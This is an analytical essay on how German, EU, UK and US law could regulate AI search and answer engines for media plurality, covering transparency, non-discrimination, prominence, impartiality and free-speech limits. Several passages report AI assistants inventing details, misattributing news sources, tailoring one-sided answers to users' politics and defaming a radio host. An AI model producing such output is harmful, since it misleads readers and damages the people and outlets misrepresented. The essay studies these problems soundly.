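On 14 July 2026 Germany's Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK), which represents the country's 14 state media authorities, ruled for the first time that German media law applies to AI search products (Reuters, *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*). The decision concerned Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. ZAK acted because of how the two services select and present other people's journalism; neither company had bought a newspaper or merged with a rival.

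Four kinds of duty could apply to such a service: to be transparent and not discriminate, to give prominence to public-service media, to be impartial, and to manage risks to society. Transparency and non-discrimination duties already apply to AI search in Germany, and risk-management duties already apply to Google Search throughout the EU. Prominence and impartiality duties apply to broadcasters and the companies that carry their programmes, though some proposals would extend prominence duties to AI services.

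### Germany's rules for media intermediaries

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty defines a media intermediary as a service that gathers, selects and presents other people's journalistic content to the public without combining it into an overall offering of its own. Search engines and social networks normally qualify. The main duties apply only to intermediaries that average at least one million monthly users in Germany and do not specialise in goods or services. ChatGPT is far above that threshold, with nearly 30 million search users in Germany if its EU search users are spread in proportion to population.

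In June, the state media authorities published a legal opinion, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), that explains the two main duties. Section 93 of the treaty requires an intermediary to publish the main criteria it uses to select and present content, the weight of each criterion, and how its algorithms work. Section 94 prohibits an intermediary from discriminating against journalistic content that depends heavily on it for visibility.

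An intermediary can discriminate in two ways. It may systematically depart from its published criteria, without good reason, to help or harm a particular outlet, or the criteria themselves may systematically hinder particular outlets. A single bad result is not enough to show discrimination. The authorities normally act only if the outlet complains, though they can act on their own in obvious cases.

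Suppose an answer about the Paramount merger links to three outlets but not to a small newspaper that did its own reporting on the deal. If the engine's published criteria favour original reporting but it consistently links to rewritten versions of the newspaper's articles, the newspaper could complain that the engine departs from its own criteria. If the engine ranks pages by how many other sites link to them, the newspaper could try arguing that this criterion is itself unfair, but the engine's owner might defend it as a reasonable sign of quality.

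Article 6(5) of the DMA would probably not help this newspaper, because the engine is not favouring a service of its own. Section 94 does not require such favouring. It also covers political bias in choosing sources, since deliberately over- or under-representing outlets because of their politics is a standard example of systematic discrimination. Oster and Busch think the two rules can apply side by side, because Article 6(5) protects fair markets and Section 94 protects media diversity.

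Section 94 does not guarantee a range of views. An engine that applied neutral criteria consistently would probably comply even if it cited five newspapers with the same opinion of the merger.

### When the service writes its own text

The definition of an intermediary assumes that the service shows other people's content. Oster and Busch argue that an AI answer, even an accurate one, is usually the provider's own content because the condensed text appears in none of the sources. They compare it to a summary of an academic article that the article's author might well reject. The Munich court took the same view of AI Overviews in May. According to the headnotes of its judgment, LG München I (2026), Google cannot rely on the Digital Services Act (DSA) liability protection for companies that host other people's material.

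On this view, the duties of an intermediary mostly do not apply to the text of an answer. The provider is liable if the text breaks the law, but German law has no general rule against false statements. In Oster and Busch's example, an AI search engine invents information shortly before a federal election. There may be no rule against this unless the information defames somebody or damages a business. Journalists have to follow recognised professional standards, but German law does not regard text that no human has checked as journalism. The provider therefore has no duty to explain its selection, as an intermediary would, or to check the facts, as a journalist would.

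Links are different because the linked pages plainly belong to someone else. Oster and Busch distinguish links offered as further reading from links that support a particular statement. The provider is an intermediary when it offers links as further reading. A link that supports a statement is part of the provider's own text, like a reference in an essay, so the intermediary rules do not apply. Oster and Busch expect most links to be further reading. But a provider could reduce its duties by attaching every link to a sentence, which is also the most useful format for readers who want to check a claim.

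ZAK chairman Thorsten Schmiege said that "AI search engines and chatbots are content providers", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. The ZAK also treats them as intermediaries when they show other people's content as sources or in lists of links. It ruled that Perplexity had failed to publish the required information and to name a legal representative in Germany. It also ruled that Google had broken the transparency rules and the ban on discrimination, because its own AI text took the best position on the page and pushed down links to journalism. The rulings took effect immediately, and the companies had a month to appeal.

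The discrimination finding goes further than any decision the European Commission has made about AI Overviews. It may be vulnerable in court, because Section 94 protects particular outlets, while an overview pushes every newspaper down the page. The Decoder doubts that moving the links up would help, because people seldom click once they have an answer. The browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen is some evidence that it would, because almost all the lost clicks came from overviews at the top of the page.

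Schmiege has said that whether intermediary rules or content-provider rules apply depends on how each service uses AI, and that regulators must examine each case (*Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, Politik & Kultur). Case-by-case decisions can accommodate new products, but they make it hard for a company to know its duties before it launches one.

Oster and Busch would instead create a separate legal category for AI services. Providers would have to name and link their sources, take all technically possible measures against invented content, and tell users when an answer is tailored to them. They would also be banned from discriminating against journalistic content, in the text of an answer as well as in its links. The proposal addresses a real gap, though the state media authorities, which published the opinion, would gain powers from it.

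In September, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that the German states wanted a new media treaty to regulate providers of AI-based information systems. Oster and Busch advise the states to base such rules explicitly on media diversity. EU law already harmonises much of online safety regulation but leaves media plurality largely to the member states.

### The broadcasters' study of news errors

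Public broadcasters have supplied much of the evidence in this debate. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the broadcasters' international association, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public-service media organisations in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages.

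The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31% of answers had serious ones, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of answers to its questions with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this one.

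The assistants have changed considerably since they gave these answers in mid-2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The broadcasters were also often judging how the assistants treated their own journalism, and they have an interest in stricter rules for AI companies. The study included no comparison with human journalists answering the same questions or with a page of search results. But it covered enough countries and languages that the faults are unlikely to have come from one unusual newsroom or a badly translated question.

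The EBU used the study's results to press regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. The study is better evidence for a duty to attribute sources correctly than for a duty to favour public broadcasters. If an assistant invents quotations and attributes them to the BBC, having it cite the BBC more often could increase the damage.

### Prominence and must-carry rules

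Must-carry rules require cable companies and similar operators to transmit certain channels. Prominence rules require companies to make certain channels or apps easy to find. In Germany, the start screen of a smart television must give easy access to public broadcasters and to private ones that contribute particularly to diversity. In the UK, the Media Act 2024 extends prominence rules from programme guides to the apps of public-service broadcasters on connected televisions. EU law allows member states to adopt such rules but does not require them to.

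These laws concern television and radio, so they do not require an assistant to cite a public broadcaster. In July 2025, Ofcom recommended that public-service programmes should also be easy to find on YouTube, through legislation if necessary. In October 2025, a paper for the German states' broadcasting commission set out possible rules for AI services. Oster and Busch developed that approach in June 2026 and proposed requiring AI search engines to make especially trustworthy providers, such as public broadcasters, easy to find.

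An official can check whether the broadcaster's app is in the first row of a television's start screen. In an AI-written answer, prominence could mean at least three things: the engine must use the broadcaster's reporting, name the broadcaster in the text, or put its link first. An engine could put the link first without using anything from the broadcaster's article.

For the Paramount question, a German public broadcaster might have only a short report based on agency copy, while an American trade newspaper has interviewed the people involved. A prominence rule that covered every answer would put the weaker source first. The rule would work better if it applied only where the broadcaster had substantial reporting of its own, but someone would then have to judge what is substantial. The broadcaster would also have to allow the engine to crawl its site, since an engine cannot give prominence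 to articles it is not allowed to use.

### Whether prominence entrenches established outlets

Critics often object that prominence rules guarantee a place to well-known institutions and leave newer outlets to compete for the rest. How far this is true depends on which outlets the engine cited before the rule. Suppose a rule in the earlier country with four outlets reserves a third of all news citations for one public broadcaster, and the engine divides the other two-thirds as it did before.

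| Outlet | Citations without the rule (%) | A third reserved for E, which the engine had not cited (%) | A third reserved for A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40.0 | 73.3 |
| B | 25 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| C | 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| D | 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| E | 0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| **HHI** | **4,350** | **3,044** | **5,711** |

The rule makes citations much less concentrated if the engine had overlooked the broadcaster, but more concentrated if the broadcaster was already the leading source. In both cases outlet D, the smallest, loses a third of its citations. The objection is therefore stronger in a country like the UK, where the BBC has a very large news audience, than in one where the public broadcaster has a small audience. Even in the UK, an engine might cite the BBC much less than the size of its audience would suggest, so a regulator would need the citation records before deciding.

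Lawmakers could reduce the harm to small outlets by opening the protected list to any outlet that meets published criteria. Germany does something similar for private broadcasters, which can qualify through news coverage or regional programmes. A rule could also reserve some places for local reporting, which would be more useful to outlet D than a general promise of equal treatment. But a longer list makes protection less valuable to each outlet, because an answer with three visible links cannot give prominence to 200 outlets. Rotating the links would be fair to the outlets but might not give readers the best source for their question.

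### Impartiality across private conversations

British law requires news on licensed television and radio to be accurate and impartial to a degree that suits the subject and the programme. Ofcom's rules call this "due" impartiality, which does not require equal time for every view. On major political controversies, a broadcaster must include an appropriately wide range of significant views, in one programme or across a series of clearly linked ones. The rules do not cover newspapers or answer engines. The United States abandoned a related rule for broadcasters, the fairness doctrine, in 1987.

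Whether a composed answer meets the standard would depend heavily on the question. A reader who asks why critics object to the Paramount merger has asked for one side, so an answer that gives only the critics' reasons may be fair. The same answer would be one-sided if the reader had asked whether the merger will be good for viewers. An assistant might give the companies' reply in response to a follow-up question, but many readers won't ask one.

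A television programme is the same for everyone who watches it, and the broadcaster keeps a recording, so Ofcom can watch it if a viewer complains. But normally only the user sees a conversation with an assistant, and the same question may get a different answer an hour later.

The option of balancing views across a series is especially hard to adapt to AI assistants. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 conservative users only the case against a wealth tax and 1,000 liberal users only the case for it. The two sides get equal space across all 2,000 conversations, but no user sees both. Timoneda's audit suggests this could happen. A regulator would have to test the answers each group receives, because the average across all users could hide the imbalance.

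The number of conversations is less of an obstacle than it seems. To estimate the share of one-sided answers to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, 0.5 is the share that requires the largest sample, and 0.02 is the margin of error. The required sample size is practically the same whether the assistant gives a million answers or a billion. But an auditor who wants this precision for each of 50 subjects, and separately for liberal and conservative users, needs 100 such samples, or about 240,000 answers. Classifying that many would require software, which might itself be politically biased.

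Privacy is a harder problem, because a random sample of real conversations would include people's medical worries and family quarrels. The company could classify conversations internally and publish only totals, but outsiders would have to trust the classification. Auditors could instead use scripted test accounts, as Timoneda did. These protect privacy but may not behave like real users, who have years of stored history.

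Everyone involved would also have to agree on what counts as impartial. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests one possible standard, which is whether people on opposite sides approve of the same answer to a similar degree. This avoids leaving the judgment to a single official, but it could reward answers that leave out anything contentious, so an auditor would need to check separately whether the answer includes the main arguments.

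The German proposal to tell users when an answer is tailored to them requires much less. A user who knew about the tailoring could ask for the other side, although the disclosure would not itself make the answer balanced.

### ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Search as a very large online search engine in 2023. On 31 August 2026, it gave ChatGPT the same status, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission also designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms that day, bringing the total to 28 services (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

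The Commission's announcement sets the compliance deadline at four months from notification, in January 2027, so ChatGPT's extra duties have not yet begun. At least one news report instead gave the deadline as the end of November.

The designation is based on the 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, but it is less clear how much of the product it covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine find no sign that the decision separates these functions, and compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covers the social network but not private messages. They also suggest that the duties could extend to the chat function, because the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems".

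That argument is strong when ChatGPT searches for recent articles and the model writes the answer, because the model determines what the user learns from the search. It is weaker when the model answers from its training data alone. If OpenAI assessed only page retrieval, it could leave out the stage at which the model drops an article's main argument.

The DSA may also not cover AI answers. It regulates intermediary services, which normally handle information that other people provide. Oster and Busch, writing before the designation, concluded that AI answers usually fall outside it because they are the provider's own content. But they found good arguments on the other side. Lawmakers added search engines late in the negotiations and never fitted them properly into the DSA's categories. The DMA's closely related definition calls a search engine a digital service and does not mention intermediaries.

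Only the EU courts can settle the point. OpenAI would have some difficulty raising it because, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the company has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties for search engines in its own transparency reports since 2024. The German rulings need not conflict with the designation, because OpenAI could be liable for ChatGPT's text as its own content and still have to manage the risks of a service that searches the web. But the legal basis would be firmer if lawmakers clarified it, and they will have an opportunity when the Commission reports on the DSA, which it must do by November 2027.

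### What OpenAI will have to assess

A designated company must assess the systemic risks of its service once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks listed in the DSA include harm to fundamental rights, among them media freedom and pluralism, and harm to civic discourse and elections. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

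A single answer that left out the critics of the Paramount merger would not breach these duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. On that view, if OpenAI found that ChatGPT took most of its political reporting in one country from two publishers, it might have to change how the system selects sources or explain why the concentration was not a serious risk. The DSA sets no maximum share for any publisher and no minimum number of viewpoints, so two companies could measure the same concentration and reach different conclusions, at least until the Commission objected.

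The assessment should also cover ChatGPT's advertising. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers could buy space in ChatGPT across Europe. OpenAI will have to publish a searchable record of these advertisements, which researchers could use to check, for example, whether a media company in a merger dispute was advertising beside answers about news.

Independent auditors must check compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense. If ChatGPT follows the timetable of earlier designations, its first audit will finish around January 2028, and the public will see the report up to three months later. That is more than a year after the designation, and several elections will have taken place in between. An audit can also confirm that a company followed a careful procedure without showing that the procedure reduced the risk.

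Outside researchers may learn more, because the DSA gives them two kinds of access. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks and the company's response. Others, including those at non-profit organisations, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. Public data works well for studying a social network, where many posts are public, but it will probably be less useful for ChatGPT, because most of its answers are visible only to the person who asked.

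In October 2025, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests under the rules for vetted researchers, asking Google for data on how AI Overviews affect traffic to other websites. From January, researchers could ask OpenAI how many times ChatGPT cited each news outlet, by country and month, and when the company changed ChatGPT's instructions. They could then test whether a shift in sources followed a change to the instructions, which auditors cannot determine from the answers alone. OpenAI could object that some of this data reveals trade secrets or endangers security, and a regulator would have to decide how to protect it.

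### Whether Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act covers search engines

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act protects news organisations from sudden removal by large platforms. A media company can declare to a platform that it is editorially independent, follows recognised standards and does not publish AI-generated content without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration and later wants to suspend or restrict the company's content for breaching its terms and conditions, it must first give its reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply.

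Article 18 binds "very large online platforms", as the DSA defines them. The DSA puts search engines in a separate category, which includes Google Search and ChatGPT, so Article 18 as worded does not apply to either. The German state media authorities appear to read it the same way, since their joint organisation, die medienanstalten (2026), has recommended expressly including search engines in the Act.

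heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?* reported that the Commission was checking AI Overviews against the Media Freedom Act and described a duty on platform operators to guarantee access to a wide range of independent media. The Act does recognise a right to such access, but Article 3 places the duty on member states. It could support a new national law on answer engines, but it does not itself require Google to change an answer.

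Extending Article 18 to search engines would help newspapers in only some cases. If OpenAI excluded a newspaper's war reporting from ChatGPT under a policy on graphic violence, the newspaper would get the reasons and a day to respond before the exclusion took effect. But most newspapers missing from an answer are missing because the system ranked other sources higher. A lower ranking does not involve a breach of the company's terms, so a newspaper that lost half its citations after a ranking change would have no right under Article 18 to an explanation or a reply.

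## Free-speech limits and the risk of government control

American lawmakers could not simply copy Germany's ban on discriminating against news outlets or Britain's impartiality rules. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press, and it protects companies as well as individuals. European law also protects free expression, but it allows governments to promote media plurality and sometimes requires them to.

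### From news agencies to cable television

The Associated Press (AP), the largest American news agency, belonged to its member newspapers, and its by-laws let members obstruct the admission of local competitors. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court noted that a new morning paper in New York would have had to pay more than $1.4 million to join over a member's objection. AP argued that applying antitrust law to these rules abridged the freedom of the press. The Court disagreed, writing that "freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some". The order against AP only stopped members from using the by-laws to keep news from their competitors, and did not require any newspaper to print anything.

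Broadcasters have had to accept more government control over what they air. In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station carried an attack on Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. The FCC, the broadcasting regulator, ordered the station to give Cook free time to reply under the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover public issues and reflect opposing views. The Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) upheld the order because frequencies were scarce. The court reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away, so it may require the other 10 to share their frequencies. It added that the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount". The Free Speech Center's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* notes that the ruling did not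 explicitly uphold the fairness doctrine as a whole.

Scarcity of this kind does not apply to AI answer engines, since nobody needs a government licence to launch one. Building one is very expensive, but the Supreme Court did not accept the cost of entry as a reason to regulate newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that criticised them. The court had some sympathy for the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion, but it held that editors decide what goes into a newspaper and that the state may not override them.

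Congress required cable operators to reserve some channels for local broadcast stations. The operators objected that they chose what to carry, as editors do. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the Supreme Court agreed in 1994 that the First Amendment protected this choice, but it upheld the rule in 1997. Congress wanted to preserve local stations for households without cable, an aim unrelated to the opinions anyone expressed. Cable operators also controlled the wire into the home, so subscribers could not easily get an excluded station another way.

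### What courts have decided about feeds and search results

In 2021 Texas barred large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a similar law. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not considered everything the laws covered. It also explained that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they apply their content rules to their main feeds. Texas wanted to correct what it considered a bias against conservatives, but the Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

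The same opinion names competition law as a legitimate way to protect the public's access to many sources, and describes the cable rule as competition policy. An American enforcer could therefore defend a remedy as a way to open the market to competitors, but would probably lose if it defended the remedy as a way to correct the answers' political slant.

*Moody* leaves several questions open. The majority did not consider feeds that respond only to what users do online and apply no content standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), a commentary for the privacy group EPIC, concludes that the court protected only curation that enforces a platform's own guidelines. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company relies on a language model to determine which posts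 are "hateful" and remove them. She also listed Google Search among the functions that would need separate analysis.

Lower courts are now considering these questions. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) reports that the Florida case will go to trial. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in San Jose held that platforms have a protected right to block content but not to recommend it. The article strongly criticises this distinction. An answer engine both recommends and blocks content whenever it picks three sources and leaves out the rest.

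Two older rulings protected search rankings. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a suit by Search King, an advertising company whose score in Google's ranking system had fallen sharply. The court treated the score as Google's opinion of a website's importance. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed *Zhang v. Baidu*, in which democracy activists alleged that the Chinese search engine Baidu had left their writing out of its American results at the Chinese government's request. The judge compared Baidu to a newspaper editor.

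Neither case involved an antitrust claim, so they only weakly support the idea that Google is allowed to favour its own services. *Zhang* may also be a less secure precedent than it was. Barrett pointed out in *Moody* that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that a platform's claim to those rights may be weaker if foreign executives decide which views it carries.

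### Whether an AI answer is speech

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a developer seeking free-speech protection for its output has to rely on its own rights or those of its users. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot from Character Technologies. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but was "not prepared" to hold that those words were speech. The case was settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed that refusal. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) contrasts the case with one in Georgia, where ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The judge there applied ordinary defamation law, much as if a publisher had written the text, and ruled for OpenAI without addressing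 whether the output was speech.

Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a similar pending case, in which OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence to a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University.

The argument from developers' rights is that developers make expressive choices. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association that represents large platforms, gave the example of deciding how firmly a model contradicts users who are wrong. Megan Iorio of EPIC told the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not. A company that instructs its assistant to avoid taking sides on abortion has clearly made an editorial choice. It is harder to say that anyone chose to omit a particular newspaper from an answer when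 nobody at the company knew the question had been asked.

The argument from users' rights doesn't depend on whether the speaker has rights. Barthold observed that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. Dobson Santiago relies on a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring people to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. The readers could object even though the foreign senders might have had no rights. Audience rights, which justified regulating broadcasters in *Red Lion*, would here limit what the government can do to AI companies.

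This argument seems likely to succeed for answers about public affairs, because such answers plainly give people information. It also creates a risk that companies will use it against every rule that affects a chatbot. Dobson Santiago would therefore protect the ideas and information in the output but not the functional design of the system, and admits that the two are hard to separate in a product made of words. Some rules for answer engines are easy to classify. A rule about which assistant opens when someone holds down a phone's button concerns function, while a rule about which arguments an answer must include concerns content.

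### How different rules would probably fare in American courts

| Rule | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Share search data; no exclusive default contracts | *Associated Press* | Valid |
| Publish facts about ownership, advertising and citations | Rulings on compelled disclosure | Valid if factual and not too burdensome |
| Display rivals' services as prominently as one's own | *Turner*, against *Search King* and *Zhang* | Uncertain |
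| Cite particular outlets | *Tornillo* | Probably invalid |
| Include opposing views | *Tornillo* and *Moody* | Almost certainly invalid |

The remedies on default contracts and search data in the Google case are the safest on free-speech grounds because they leave Google free to answer questions as it likes. Rules that open phones to rival assistants should also be fairly safe, because a phone's operating system is more like a shopping centre than a newspaper. The Congressional Research Service notes that a state could require a shopping centre to let students hand out leaflets, because the owner was not expressing anything by admitting them.

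In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether a disclosure requirement unduly burdens expression. The two appeals courts had disagreed about requiring platforms to explain each decision to remove a post. One thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would discourage platforms from moderating at all, while the other thought the requirement would only expand a complaints process that the platforms already ran. A monthly table of how often an assistant cites each news outlet would be much less burdensome than a written explanation of every answer.

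What a law requires companies to disclose also matters. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism, because this forced them to give opinions on contested questions. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announces a challenge to a law that would make websites display state-written warnings. Requiring answer engines to label an answer "politically unbalanced" would invite the same objection, unlike requiring them to publish citation counts.

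Rules requiring equal treatment of rivals are the least predictable category. Suppose Congress copied the EU's ban on self-preferencing and a comparison site demanded a product grid as prominent as Google's. The site would describe the law as competition policy, like the cable rule, and Google would describe its page as opinions about what users want. The site has a reasonable case for shopping or flights, where equal display does not make Google endorse a political message. For news, the same law would soon have a judge deciding whether two explanations of a war deserve equal space.

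Supporters of a duty to cite local newspapers would need to rely on *Turner*. They could argue that Congress wanted to save local reporting, whatever opinions the newspapers held. But most people can switch assistants more easily than they could have installed a second cable. The cable rule also left the operator's other channels unchanged, whereas a required citation could change the text of the answer. A separate row of local links below the answer would be easier to defend because the developer could still write what it wanted.

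A rule requiring answers about the Paramount merger to include the companies' reply to their critics could not survive a First Amendment challenge. The government would be ordering a private speaker to add a viewpoint, as Florida did with the *Miami Herald*.

### European duties to protect pluralism

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU member state, protects the right to impart and receive information. Governments may restrict this right only by law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights has held that Article 10 can also require governments to act. Italy gave the broadcaster Centro Europa 7 a national television licence in 1999 but no frequencies until 2009. In 2012 the court found that this violated Article 10 and held that states have a positive obligation to create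 a legal framework that guarantees effective pluralism in broadcasting.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has similarly held since 1961 that the constitution requires lawmakers to organise broadcasting so that neither the state nor a single social group controls it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires respect for media pluralism.

These duties bind governments, so a newspaper could not use them directly to demand a place in ChatGPT's answers. They also leave governments wide discretion over how to protect pluralism, and the leading cases concern broadcasting. Still, because of these duties, a European court would accept promoting a wider range of views as a legitimate reason to restrict an AI company, whereas the US Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected that reason.

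The main limit in Europe is proportionality. The government must show that a rule serves its aim, that a milder rule would not work as well, and that the burden is not excessive. The case of NIT, a Moldovan television channel that supported the Communist opposition, indicates how strict a rule on balance can be. Moldova's regulator revoked the channel's licence in 2012 for repeatedly failing to report political news in a balanced way. Ten years later, the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision by 14 votes to 3. It took into account that the regulator had tried lighter penalties first, and that NIT could challenge the decision in the Moldovan courts, still publish online, and apply for a new licence after a year.

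An answer engine could argue that it differs from NIT because it has no licence and its users choose what to ask. A duty to publish selection criteria would probably satisfy the proportionality test because it would not change the answers. A duty to give public broadcasters prominence would be easier to justify in a box of links than in the text of an answer. A requirement that every political answer give opposing views would be much harder to defend, especially if the government had not first tried telling users when an answer was tailored to them. It would also apply when users had deliberately asked for only one side.

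The judges in NIT's case found no sign that Moldova had wanted to silence criticism of the government. Even so, a regulator had taken NIT, an opposition channel, off the air for being unbalanced, and a less scrupulous government could use the same power against a channel it disliked.

### How officials can use power over the media

The strongest objection to regulating AI answers for plurality is that someone has to decide which views are missing, and the people in office have the most to gain from that decision. At the September panel, Iorio called officials' wish to control what people see perhaps the largest First Amendment danger in this area, although her organisation supports regulation of AI companies. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if AI output had no protection, the government would have almost limitless power over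 what these systems may tell people. Barthold argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that government power over AI outputs would be worse than the models' own faults.

The history of the fairness doctrine supports concerns about government control. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later said the administration's strategy had been to use the doctrine to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" in the hope that they would find controversy too expensive. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democratic Party officials had been involved in the journalist Fred Cook's work and in campaigns for free reply time. In *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court called the danger that stations would avoid controversy "at best speculative" and said there would be time to reconsider. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it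 discouraged stations from covering controversial issues.

In 1973, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's refusal to make broadcasters accept paid political messages, as the Democratic National Committee and an anti-war group had wanted. It did so partly because the agency would have had to decide case by case who should be heard and when. An AI assistant answers millions of questions a day, so a regulator that did this for AI answers would have far more decisions to make and far more opportunities to favour its allies.

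A recent attempt to define neutrality for AI was openly one-sided. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers were not to build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or could readily see them. The order's example of bias was "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it listed concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias but no comparable ideas from the political right. An official who applied it literally could penalise an assistant for explaining the evidence on unconscious bias and ignore a slant in the other direction.

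The order covers what the government buys, and a government may choose products for its own use more freely than it may regulate what the public reads. The Supreme Court limited this freedom in 2013, when it ruled that the government could not require health organisations to adopt its view of prostitution as their own in return for funding. The order was also milder than its title suggests, because developers could comply by disclosing their instructions and test results, which would help outside auditors. Even so, a contract can affect the public version of an assistant, because a developer that wants government business may find it simpler to change one model for everybody than to maintain two. No court would review the change unless someone challenged it.

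The day after that order, the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, the owner of CBS, to Skydance. Trump had sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had reopened a complaint about the same broadcast. Paramount settled the lawsuit for $16 million in early July and maintained that the settlement had nothing to do with the sale. Skydance then promised the FCC that the merged company's programming would reflect a diversity of viewpoints and that it would appoint an ombudsman to receive complaints of bias. Anna Gomez, the only commissioner to vote against approval, objected that the FCC was imposing unprecedented controls on newsroom decisions.

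No one can prove what would have happened if Paramount had refused to settle, which is part of why this kind of pressure works. The FCC had no general power to order CBS to be balanced, and the Supreme Court would probably have struck down a law that required it. But Skydance needed the FCC's consent to transfer the broadcast licences, and a company waiting for approval of an $8 billion deal has good reason to make promises that no court would order.

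Politicians can also intervene to help a deal go through. In August 2026 Techdirt, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had quietly pressed for the states' antitrust suit against Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery to be dropped. In Hungary, the media regulator blocked a merger between two foreign-owned publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier, in 2011. But when the owners of more than 400 pro-government outlets donated them to a single foundation in 2018, the government declared the deal to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from both competition and media-plurality review.

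The objection is therefore very strong against any authority that can judge the balance of answers, and against merger reviews in which politicians make the final decision. It is weaker against rules on default contracts or search data, which give officials little control over content. Doing nothing is also risky, because a government can pressure a company without any media law. Besley and Prat's model suggests that bribing every firm into silence costs more as the number of firms grows, and one dominant assistant would be a convenient target. Competition policy can reduce that danger without requiring anyone to define balance.

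### Keeping the regulator away from the answers

The most obvious safeguard is a regulator that ministers do not control. Germany has gone furthest. In 2014 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may hold at most a third of the seats on the bodies that supervise the public broadcaster ZDF. A law on answer engines could apply the same limit to its regulator, give the regulator's members long, fixed terms, and prevent ministers from cutting its budget in retaliation. Rules on party membership alone are not enough. No more than three of the FCC's five members may belong to one party, but it approved the Skydance deal by two votes to one, with the two Republicans in the majority.

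In Britain, the culture secretary both starts a plurality review and decides its outcome. Parliament could transfer the final decision to Ofcom or the CMA and leave ministers with a published right to comment. This would reduce democratic accountability, since voters can remove a minister but not a regulator. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for decisions about who owns the press, because the press may be reporting on the minister who decides.

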